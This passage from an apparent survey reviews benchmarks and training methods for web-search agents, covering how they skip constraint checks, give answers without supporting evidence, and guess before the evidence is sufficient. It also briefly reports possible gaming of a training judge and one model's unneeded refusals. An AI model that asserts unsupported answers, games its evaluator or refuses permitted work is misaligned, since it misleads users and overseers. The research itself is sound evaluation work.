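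The questions also have no parallel constraints to skip. They test whether an agent can find its way along a chain.

### Facts too recent to remember

The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* are hard to answer from memory because each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Annotators started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, from which the researchers had removed famous events and facts that were likely to change.

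Verifiers then looked for older sources that could replace the recent ones, and removed any question for which they found them. They also had several language models propose rival answers and checked by hand whether any satisfied every constraint. This search for rivals is more active than BrowseComp's, whose writers relied mainly on their knowledge of the subject. It protects against a second valid answer, but it doesn't ensure that each question has a rival that satisfies all but one constraint.

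Without search tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop from BrowseComp as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results show a wider range, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6.

The researchers attribute the drop to models no longer getting help from memory. They report that people solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31% of a sample from the new benchmark, so the new questions don't seem inherently harder. However, how well a model answers from memory is a poor predictor of how much its score fell. In the earlier closed-book comparison, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% and GLM 5.1 scored 23.3%, yet MiniMax's score fell by 32.4 points and GLM's by 34.1.

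Only one clue per question has to be recent, and an agent may be able to skip some of the others. For example, one question asks for a software product with a recently disclosed vulnerability. Its clues include a World Health Organization report on the idea behind the product's name and a Canadian developer whose name contains a word for a nesting bird. An agent that identifies the developer might find the product, WorkTime, without looking for the report.

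Recent facts also become old, and later models will have been trained on them. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses this by generating questions automatically, so that old ones can be replaced. One agent gathers facts from the web and writes a question. A second removes unreliable facts and older facts that are too well known. A third turns the question into a graph and checks for redundant clues and ways to reach the answer without following the intended steps.

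The first edition has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Each answer must rest on information from 2026, though other clues can be older. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with search and 9.0% without it. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with search and 14.0% without. Memory therefore helps less here than on BrowseComp but more than on LiveBrowseComp.

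Automation also weakens the check for rival answers. Six models each answer a question three times, and the researchers discard the question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer. A question with a second valid answer would still be kept if ten attempts gave that answer. When people reviewed 400 of the questions, they found faults in about one in eight.

Wang and colleagues plan to renew the set once a year by removing questions that most leading models can answer without tools and generating new ones from more recent facts. They rule out more frequent updates because new facts are scarce and the process takes a lot of computing time, about 40,000 GPU-hours for the first edition. By the end of each cycle, many of the recent facts will be about a year old.

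Scores on this benchmark also depend on a limit of 40 tool calls. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at a lower setting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they grade only the final answer, so they can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

### Clues that identify the answer only together

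The third agent in EvoBrowseComp looks for shortcuts in a graph of the question, but a real search may bring up a page that the graph doesn't include. Deng and colleagues therefore also run a search agent on each draft question. Their method, FORT, produces training questions designed to resist the four shortcuts they identified.

FORT starts with an obscure person, place or thing, collects facts about it from different sources, and selects those that reveal little by themselves. For Marie Curie, it would use the fact that she worked at a university in France rather than the fact that she won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. It also combines facts into clues that may not appear on any single page. For example, if separate pages list concerts by two artists at the same venue, a clue can say that both performed there.

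The method then hides names and makes exact values vaguer. For example, the year 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", and an age of 42 becomes a multiple of six.

If the test agent solves a draft in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, FORT revises it. One draft about a film gave the sum of the digits in its running time and mentioned an aircraft the Soviet Union shot down in the year the film came out. The revised version states only that the digits add up to a multiple of five and that "a certain country" shot the aircraft down during the Cold War. If the agent can't solve a draft, FORT looks for ambiguity and makes the clues more precise. The revisions fixed 70% of the drafts that were too easy and led to correct solutions for 40% of those the agent had failed to solve.

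Deng and colleagues use three measures to see how an agent reaches a correct answer:

- Retrieval calls: the total number of searches and page reads.
- Answer hit time: the first round in which the correct answer appears anywhere, $T_{\text{hit}} = \min\{T_{\text{tool}}, T_{\text{model}}\}$, where $T_{\text{tool}}$ is its first appearance in retrieved text and $T_{\text{model}}$ its first appearance in the model's own text.
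- Answer before evidence: whether the model names the answer before any retrieved text does.

The third measure agrees well with human judgement. Annotators found that the model had named the answer first in 89 of 100 runs that the measure flagged and in 3 of 100 that it did not flag.

A count of calls isn't enough. In the OpenSeeker runs mentioned earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 50.2 retrieval calls when it succeeded, but the answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average.

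Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows five of the seven question sets:

| Question set | Round in which the answer first appears | Retrieval calls | Model names it before the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
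| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

FORT's answers appeared much later than those of the other sets, although its accuracy was close to REDSearcher's. OpenSeeker's answers also appeared later with this model, at round 9.3 instead of 2.5, so the measures depend on the agent as well as the questions.

FORT's controls make shortcuts harder to find. In a separate test with 3,000 questions per version, removing six of the controls raised accuracy from 64.2% to 92.0%, and the answer first appeared in round 4.5 instead of round 16.1.

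But a late first appearance shows only that the agent took a long time to find its candidate. On this measure, an agent that finds the answer at round 47 and stops at once would look better than one that finds it at round 3 and spends forty more calls checking the constraints. Weak clues also don't make every constraint necessary. In the earlier five-candidate example, no single constraint identifies A, but $c_2$ and $c_4$ together do, so an agent can skip the other two.

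### Constraints that a search engine cannot apply

An agent can put almost any ordinary clue into a query and let the search engine filter for it. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* gives the example of a request for a 2012 song that Taylor Swift recorded with another artist. Searching for those words returns "Both of Us", so the agent never has to compare her songs.

The paper's benchmark, VERITAS, prevents this with the hash constraints described earlier, which an agent can test but not search for. A task might ask for the 2012 song whose title produces a particular string under the hash function MD5. The agent has to collect the songs and test each title with a short program.

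If one of $N$ items matches, the agent has to test $(N+1)/2$ of them on average. If $k$ items match and the agent tests $T$ items chosen at random, its chance of finding all the matches is roughly

$$\left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^k.$$

With half of a large collection tested, the chance is 50% for one match and about 25% for two.

The researchers tested nine models at three levels of difficulty. Medium tasks spread the search over seven collections. Hard tasks use a detail that the agent can see only by opening each item, such as the ID of a code change. Extra-hard tasks combine seven complex searches. Given four attempts at each task, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 47.5% of medium tasks, 32.7% of hard tasks and 20.0% of extra-hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 30.0%, 36.7% and 6.7%, respectively. None of the other seven models exceeded 17.9% at any level.

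A correct answer on VERITAS is strong evidence that the agent checked the hash, since a guess among 200 songs would be right once in 200 times. But the hash alone identifies the song, so an agent that finds a match can ignore the release year and still be correct. A model that remembers an artist's titles could also test them against the hash without searching, although it is much less likely to remember the details in the hard tasks.

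Checking a hash also requires no judgement. The agent that chose Stephen Fuchs had to decide whether officiating at a wedding showed that he worked for a congregation, and decided wrongly. VERITAS mainly tests whether an agent can go through a long list of candidates, which is a different skill from judging evidence about each one.

### Candidates that fail one constraint

A near-miss candidate satisfies every constraint except one. If a question has a near miss for each constraint, an agent that skips a check risks choosing the wrong candidate. When the near miss is as easy to find as the right answer, that agent will be wrong about half the time. Even without the log, the wrong answer suggests which constraint the agent ignored.

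Among tests of search agents, *Lazy Grounding* comes closest to making partial evidence insufficient. It rewrites benchmark questions into similar ones with different answers, usually by changing a constraint or the kind of fact requested. It then adds true documents about each rewritten question and asks the agent the original. In the paper's example, the original question is which film officially won Best Picture, and the added document correctly states which film the presenters first announced.

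The evaluation covered three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark, and gave the neighbouring question's answer 27.0% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 23.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 7.7%.

Part of the difference between models came from how often they opened the added documents. In one set of 100 xbench runs, snippets from these documents appeared in every run for both Tongyi and Gemini. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in only two, so Gemini may have had fewer chances to make the mistake. The added documents can also help. Gemini's accuracy on *BrowseComp-Plus* rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with them.

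When GPT-5 mini was told to keep the question's constraints in mind and state what each piece of evidence supports, its rate of adopting the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. This suggests that some of the errors came from skipped checks.

The test still doesn't cover every constraint. Each question has only a few rewrites, and some change what the question asks for instead of a constraint. For example, one question asked for a chemical's database number, and its rewrite asked for the chemical's molecular weight. An agent that answers the original question with the weight has made an error, but it hasn't failed to check a candidate against a constraint.

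InteractComp (Deng et al.) would become a near-miss test if each question included one of the details that distinguish the answer from its better-known rival.

*Era by Eon* (2026) applies a related idea to company records. Its questions must have a unique answer, and the obvious record must give the wrong one. In one example, a contract lists a service credit of 0%, but the correct figure is 15%. To find it, the agent must also use a remark in the sales-call system and a set of support tickets. The rule guards against reading only the obvious record, but an agent might still skip one of the others.

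Two benchmarks for planning tasks, neither of which involves searching the web, use programs to generate wrong candidates systematically. For each requirement, *CRAB-Bench* (2026) creates realistic options that violate it, such as afternoon flights for a traveller who needs a morning one. It also creates options that fail only in combination, such as a $400 hotel when every flight costs $350 and the budget is $700. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) similarly includes items that fit their own place in a plan but break a rule for the whole plan, such as a limit on total credits.

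No search benchmark appears to include a near miss for every constraint, meaning a wrong answer that fails only that constraint. LiveBrowseComp's verifiers already carry out many of the steps needed to build such a benchmark, because they collect rival answers and test them against all the constraints. If they also recorded which constraints each rival failed, they would know which checks an agent could safely skip.

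### Missing evidence and missing answers

An agent can pass a near-miss test without checking every constraint if it happens to find the right candidate first. Luck helps much less when required evidence is missing and the model can't know the answer from training. The agent should then say what it could not establish. If it gives a definite answer instead, it didn't require support for every constraint.

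Some benchmarks don't allow agents to answer that evidence is missing. Under one prompt in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), "not found" is not an accepted answer and the agent must keep searching. A benchmark with this instruction can't show whether the agent would otherwise have reported that evidence was missing.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran removed the supporting articles and any other passage containing the answer, and let agents decline to answer. With the ordinary search tool, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 0.4% of the single-step questions and 2.0% of the HotpotQA questions. It answered about 41% of each set correctly from memory and gave wrong or hedged answers to about half. So it answered more than 90% of the questions, although no passage it saw contained the correct answer.

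Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, declined to answer 15.6% of the questions in one set and 40.7% in the other. Opus, the stronger model, declined much less often. When a system prompt told Opus to answer "unknown" if it lacked supporting evidence, it declined about 20% of the time. Its low rate with the ordinary prompt was therefore partly due to its instructions, but most of the unsupported answers remained even with the new prompt. Scoring was by text matching, which probably overstates the share of wrong answers.

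Because these questions concern public facts, the test mixes remembering with guessing. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) avoids this by using invented records. Its 72 tasks cover business deals, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has six short documents, and on 58 tasks the system lacks permission to see evidence it needs for a complete answer.

One task asks whether a company should go ahead with a transaction involving Westbridge MedTech. The visible documents support proceeding with caution. A hidden document reveals an uninsured liability, which would change the recommendation to stopping the deal. The system can't know about the liability, but it can see from one visible document that restricted material has been left out, so it should report the gap and make no recommendation.

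Tallam scores four things separately: whether the answer is correct given the visible evidence, whether the system recognizes that the evidence is incomplete, how well it describes the gap, and how often it gives an incomplete answer that looks complete (the "unsafe completeness" rate). With separate scores, a system can't do well by refusing everything, because the evidence is complete on 14 tasks and a partial answer is acceptable on some of the others.

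A simple program that always answers from the visible documents has an unsafe completeness rate of 100%. On the 21 incomplete business-deal tasks, Claude Haiku made this error six times, GPT-4o once, and the other three language models never. None of the five models made it on the compliance audits. Tallam gave the security incidents only to three Claude models. None of them made the error, but Haiku refused 21.4% of the time when a partial answer would have been acceptable.

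These low rates may not carry over to web search. In these tests the system doesn't have to find anything, and in the Westbridge task a document states that evidence is missing, which search agents are seldom told. The facts are also invented, so the models couldn't answer from memory, whereas Opus 5.5 often could on the public questions that Chandradevan and colleagues used.

A question with no valid answer would be a stricter test, because any name the agent gave would fail at least one constraint. MuSiQue has questions that can't be answered from the supplied text, and AgentAbstain includes general tasks with conflicting constraints, but there appears to be no published set of multi-constraint web questions that have no answer. To write such a question, researchers would have to show that nobody on the open web satisfies every constraint, which is as hard as showing that only one person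 does.

A closed collection of invented records makes this much easier. Researchers could write each question once and prepare two versions of the records, changing a single fact in the second so that the only valid candidate fails one constraint. An agent would get credit only if it named the candidate in the first version and reported the failed constraint in the second. VERITAS could provide a simpler test, since a hash chosen at random would almost certainly match no item in the collection.

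## Trials in which agents are made to keep track of constraints

If agents skip constraints because they lose track of them, an agent that can see which constraints are still open should skip fewer. Testing this requires a trial that changes only the tracking, since an audit of finished runs can't test it. Several teams have built agents that keep a list of constraints or check their answers against one, and others have trained agents to gather more evidence, but most of these teams measured only accuracy.

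### Showing the agent its open constraints

LiveLedger, by Ko and colleagues, runs a version of their ledger while the agent is searching. After each turn, a model reads the new search results and updates the support for each candidate and constraint. The software adds the updated ledger to the agent's context before the agent writes its next thought. This version leaves out belief because the agent has not yet reacted to the results.

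The two ReAct agents in the trial kept the table themselves, so in each agent the same model searched and tracked constraints. Tongyi's training had made it unreliable at keeping the table, so gpt-oss-20b kept it instead, and the software attached the table to the search results.

| Agent | Accuracy | UAR |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| The same, told to wait and recheck | 41.3% | 52.9% |
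| The same, with LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% |

Only the larger ReAct agent improved clearly. With LiveLedger it answered 25 more of the 215 questions correctly, and its UAR fell by 26.5 points. (The paper's text gives 27.5 in one place, but its table and abstract support 26.5.) The share of its correct answers that were underverified fell from about 56% to about 35%.

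The smaller ReAct agent gave eleven more correct answers and eleven fewer underverified ones, changes small enough to be due to chance. Tongyi's changes of 2.2 and 0.7 points are well within sampling error. The larger ReAct agent also had more room to improve, since it started with a higher UAR. Ko and colleagues think that a more capable model makes better use of the table.

LiveLedger changed the failure patterns of the two ReAct agents differently. In the larger agent, premature exits fell from 60% to about a third of runs, and stagnation fell from 56% to about 40%. In the smaller one, premature exits fell from 55% to 45%, but stagnation rose from 34% to 42% and bare assertions became more common. Of the smaller agent's runs that had ended in a premature exit, 34 no longer showed any failure, but 29 now stagnated. The table may have shown this agent what was missing without helping it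 find the evidence.

Ko and colleagues illustrate LiveLedger with the rabbi question. The agent searched for both congregations in one query and found Feldman's biography, and the table then showed all four constraints as satisfied. The first table in their printed log appears after the agent has found Feldman, so the example doesn't show the table redirecting a search.

### A reminder without a table

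LiveLedger adds a table, but it also uses extra computing time because it calls a model after every turn. To test whether extra computing time alone would work as well, Ko and colleagues ran the larger ReAct agent with a simple reminder. When the agent tried to answer, the software blocked the answer and added this to the agent's reasoning: "Wait. Let me check whether we've verified all constraints the answer should satisfy." It did this up to three times per run, within the usual limit of 100 turns.

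The reminder lowered the UAR by 23.4 points, almost as much as LiveLedger did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 11.6 for LiveLedger.

The reminder doesn't list which constraints are unverified. If the agent still found evidence for many more of its answers, it could often work out what was missing and find it. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from not stopping to check, rather than from being unable to keep track of the constraints. Nearly all of the improvement was on questions the agent already answered correctly.

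Accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the reminder comes late. By the time an agent tries to answer "Stephen Fuchs", it has already settled on him, and a reminder to check may only lead to more searches about Fuchs. An agent that sees an open constraint early can still switch to someone else. With the reminder, the agent considered fewer distinct candidates per turn than without any help. With LiveLedger, all three agents considered more, and the smaller ReAct agent considered almost twice as many.

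This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because LiveLedger and the reminder differ in both content and timing. Ko and colleagues didn't test a reminder after every turn or a table shown only once at the end, either of which would separate the two effects. The 9.4-point gap in accuracy is also only about twice its standard error, so the true difference could be much smaller.

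The reminder added about 27 turns to runs that already averaged about 43, while LiveLedger shortened runs. These counts leave out the calls that update LiveLedger's table, so they don't show that LiveLedger uses less computation overall. Longer runs are more likely to reach the limit without an answer, and the UAR doesn't count such runs as underverified. The reminder's two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 215, so a few runs may be missing from its results.

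### When the tracker and the evaluator share mistakes

LiveLedger and the evaluator that computes the UAR follow the same scheme, and both use gpt-oss models. For the larger ReAct agent, gpt-oss-120b searched, kept the table and evaluated the run. If it misread a snippet, as happened with the wedding, the table would show the agent that the constraint was satisfied, and the evaluator would probably count it as satisfied too. The UAR would then fall even though the agent had done no more checking.

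Shared mistakes would produce more wrong answers marked as verified. Such answers rose from about 7% of questions for the larger ReAct agent without LiveLedger to 17% (37 questions) with it. Ko and colleagues blamed most of these 37 cases on the answer key, but their review looked for evaluator errors in only some of them. Part of the increase may reflect real improvement, because a better agent would find more valid answers that the key omits, but the extent of shared mistakes is unclear.

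Mistakes shared by the tracker and the evaluator don't affect accuracy, because GPT-5 graded the answers against a key. The larger agent's rise in accuracy is therefore better evidence than its fall in UAR that LiveLedger changed how it searched. The UAR of the agent given the reminder is also easier to trust, because that agent had no tracker. UAR fell much less for the other two agents, for which the smaller gpt-oss model kept the table and the larger one evaluated the runs. This may be because the smaller model is a worse tracker, or because it makes fewer of the same mistakes as the evaluator.

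### Scoring several candidates against one list

An agent with LiveLedger can ignore its table. FineVerify, the method that Zhao and colleagues also used to find benchmark errors, instead lets a fixed rule choose the answer. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the question into sub-questions, which stay the same from then on.
2. The model searches and proposes a candidate.
3. The model searches again, this time to check the candidate, and labels each sub-question as supported, not found or contradicted.
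4. The software calculates the share of sub-questions that are supported. If the share is 1, it stops and returns the candidate. Otherwise the model makes another attempt.

After a set number of attempts (four in the main test), the software returns the highest-scoring candidate. On the rabbi question, Feldman would score 1. Fuchs should score only 0.5, because two of the four constraints depend on a post at Keneseth Israel that he never held.

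Zhao and colleagues compared FineVerify with other ways of choosing from the same four attempts, using 564 questions from four benchmarks. The costs are for GPT-5-mini.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-flash | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% | $0.11 |
| Most frequent answer | 60.1% | 73.1% | $0.41 |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% | $0.41 |
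| One overall verification score per answer | 64.7% | 75.2% | $0.59 |
| New answer written from all four | 66.3% | 76.8% | $0.48 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% | $0.45 |

FineVerify gained 8.2 points over a single attempt with GPT-5-mini and 5.6 with Gemini. Most of the GPT-5-mini gain is available without checking any sub-questions, since choosing the answer in which the model was most confident gained 6.6 points. FineVerify's lead over the next best method was about six questions with GPT-5-mini and one with Gemini. On each benchmark, the 95% ranges for GPT-5-mini overlap heavily.

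FineVerify's lead over the other methods grew as GPT-5-mini made more attempts. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, FineVerify's accuracy rose from 60.5% with four attempts to 70.0% with sixteen, while the other methods improved more slowly or levelled off.

Most of the cost comes from making four attempts. The checks add little on average because FineVerify often stops early. They add more on *BrowseComp-Plus*, where a question has about 13 sub-questions. FineVerify costs $0.44 there, compared with $0.34 for four attempts alone.

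A test of the scoring rule gives stronger evidence that checking matters. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on *BrowseComp-Plus* fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, close to the 49.5% it scored with one attempt. Searches seldom contradict a wrong candidate outright. In the sample that people reviewed, only three of the 60 checks on GPT-5-mini's wrong candidates were labelled as contradicted, so a rule that rejects only contradicted candidates would often accept the first one. GPT-5-mini's gain over a single attempt depended on treating missing evidence as a reason to keep looking. Gemini's accuracy fell by only two points in the same test.

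Two features of the *BrowseComp-Plus* test could have favoured FineVerify. First, the model could open full documents while checking a candidate answer but saw only snippets while looking for one. However, the method that gave each answer one overall score had the same access and reached 58.0%. Second, Zhao and colleagues had corrected questions in this set using errors that FineVerify helped them find. On 150 other questions that they left uncorrected, FineVerify still gained 10.7 points over a single attempt but led the next best method by only 0.7 points.

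When at least one attempt was correct, FineVerify picked a correct answer 90.7% of the time with GPT-5-mini, compared with 88.5% for selection based on stated confidence.

Human reviewers agreed with 256 of 266 labels on individual checks, so the checks seem fairly reliable. The main results include only accuracy, but FineVerify's labels are enough to calculate the share of final answers with at least one unsupported sub-question, which would be close to a UAR.

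### A checklist and a separate verification stage

FineVerify doesn't pass on to the next attempt why the last candidate failed. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to use this information. Their agent moves between three states. In the Rubric state, it writes a checklist with one criterion for each clue and one for the form of the answer. In the Answer state, it searches with the checklist in its context. In the Verify state, it searches for evidence on each criterion.

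The verifier either passes the answer or sends the agent back to the Answer state with a list of the unmet criteria, its earlier rejected answers and advice on where to search next.

The agent can also clear its context whenever it chooses, keeping a summary of established facts, rejected candidates and open leads. On one question about a Polish officer, it first tried officers one at a time, and each failed at least one constraint, such as the class of a medal or the place of burial. It recorded why each had failed, cleared its context, and then searched for the constraints together, which led it to the right officer, Hipolit Łossowski.

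Traverse scored 72.8% on BrowseComp, compared with 61.0% for the model it started from. Its DeepSearchQA score rose from 68.5 to 82.8, but it gained only 1.2 points on BrowseComp-ZH. The starting model lacked the extra training, the memory tool, the checklist and the verifier, so these gains could come from any of them.

Ma and colleagues tested some of the parts separately on 185 BrowseComp questions. The agent scored 65.2% when it decided for itself when to clear its context, compared with 55.0% when the software cleared it automatically near the limit. The average run grew from 112 turns to 218. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good runs, raised the score by 4.8 points over training the model only to copy a stronger one.

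None of these tests shows what the checklist or the verifier contributed. Ma and colleagues turned verification off when they compared training methods, and they didn't test the agent without its checklist. The score was 65.2% without verification and 72.8% for the full system, which suggests that verification may help, but the two scores come from different sets of questions, and other settings may have differed too. The results also measure only accuracy, so they don't show how often the verifier rejected an answer or whether it was right to do so.

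### Rewarding the steps that find support

Reinforcement learning for search agents usually rewards a correct final answer and spreads the reward evenly across the steps of a run, so a search that found the decisive page gets the same credit as one that found nothing. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more credit to steps that found support for a constraint.

Each training question comes with a list of hidden entities and the constraints that connect them. After a run, GPT-5.1 judges whether the documents cited in the answer support each item on the list. Credit goes to the step where a supporting document first appeared.

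The training method compares several runs on the same question and gives each run a weight $A$, which is positive for the better runs and negative for the worse ones. If a step has earned credit $c$, its weight becomes

$$A\,(1 + \operatorname{sign}(A)\,c), \qquad 0 \leq c \leq 0.1.$$

A useful step in a good run therefore gets up to 10% more reinforcement, while one in a bad run is still penalized, but by up to 10% less.

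| Training reward | BrowseComp | *BrowseComp-ZH* | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 18.9% | 30.8% | 70.0% |
| The same, with STAMP | 20.9% | 36.3% | 73.0% |
| Correct answer and cited support | 18.3% | 31.1% | 69.0% |
| The same, with STAMP | 20.5% | 34.6% | 71.0% |

Each gain on its own is small enough to be due to chance. The gain of 2.0 points on BrowseComp is little more than one standard error, and the gain of 3.0 points on xbench is only three questions. But STAMP improved both versions on all three benchmarks, which makes a real effect more likely.

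The result also depends heavily on the settings. The BrowseComp score was 17.9% with the limit on $c$ at 0.05 and 16.3% with it at 0.15, instead of 0.10. Both scores are below the 18.9% without STAMP, so the published gain may partly come from choosing the best setting.

The third row of the table shows that rewarding a whole run for citing support did not raise accuracy. The reward may still have led the agent to support more constraints, but the benchmark results can't show whether it did.

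Unlike Ma and colleagues, Xu and colleagues measured support for constraints, though only during training. The agent trained with STAMP verified a larger share of constraints throughout training than the agent rewarded only for correct answers. Training credit depended on the same kind of judgement as this measure, so the agent could have learned to satisfy the judge. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy on the three benchmarks.

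They also compared runs by the best evidence the agent cited. Answers were correct in 18.0% of runs with no support for any item on the list, 30.8% of runs that supported only hidden entities, and 69.1% of runs that verified at least one constraint. Easier questions probably account for some of this difference, since evidence for them is easier to find.

### Training on questions that resist shortcuts

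Deng and colleagues changed the questions rather than the reward, using FORT, their method for writing questions that resist shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered these questions, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate 40,000 of its successful runs. Their largest model, FORT-Searcher-35B, scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 62.9% for the model it started from and 84.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

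For this result, the software could clear the context and restart from the original question up to five times if the model ran out of turns without answering. Without restarts, training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on model size.

Training a model to imitate a strong agent's long searches would probably help whatever the questions were. To separate this effect from that of the questions, Deng and colleagues trained the same model separately on 3,000 runs from older question sets and 3,000 from FORT, both averaging 100 retrieval calls per run. The model scored 60.7% on BrowseComp after training on the older sets and 63.9% after training on FORT. Search length made a larger difference, since training on runs from the older sets that averaged 30 calls gave only 55.7%.

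All of these results measure accuracy. Training on questions that resist shortcuts may teach a model to search longer without teaching it to check every constraint. A training run counted as successful if its answer was correct, so the model may also have learned from runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro left a constraint unchecked.

### Training agents to act on what they believe

The reminder experiment suggested that an agent can often tell what it has left unchecked but answers anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) measured this behaviour directly, using visual puzzles instead of web searches. Before each action, the agents wrote down which answers they still considered possible.

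In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, an agent might write that cups 2 and 4 are possible and then answer "cup 4". The researchers looked at turns on which the evidence was insufficient and the agent still listed several possible answers. Depending on the model and benchmark, untrained agents answered on 3% to 68% of these turns.

Because each puzzle runs in a simulator, a program can work out which answers are still consistent with the evidence. Sin and colleagues based the training reward on this calculation, not on the agent's written list. If cups 2 and 4 are both still possible, the agent loses no points for lifting another cup, but it loses about seven for answering "cup 4", even if the cylinder is there, so guessing correctly earns no more than guessing wrong.

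After training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and their list was still open. They also gathered enough evidence before answering far more often:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered with sufficient evidence, before training | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Answered with sufficient evidence, after training | 51% | 12% | 74% |

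Accuracy improved for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 17.1% on average. Training that rewarded only correct final answers lowered accuracy on average.

Training did not consistently make the agents' written lists more accurate, and it did not make their answers more accurate given the same amount of evidence. It mainly changed when they stopped. Between 44% and 46% of the trained agents' answers still came too early, often because the list had narrowed to a single answer that the evidence did not yet establish. In a search agent, this would count as a bare assertion in the ledger.

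Sin and colleagues also argue that software that only rejects an agent's first answer won't solve the problem, because it can't read the evidence. The reminder for ReAct, which did improve support, was slightly different because it also specified what the agent should check when it blocked the answer.

This trial measures whether an agent had enough evidence more exactly than the others do. But its standard is looser than the UAR, because an agent can meet it with evidence for only a subset of the constraints, provided that subset identifies the answer. The method also needs a program that can list every possible answer and what each action would reveal, and nobody has such a program for the open web.
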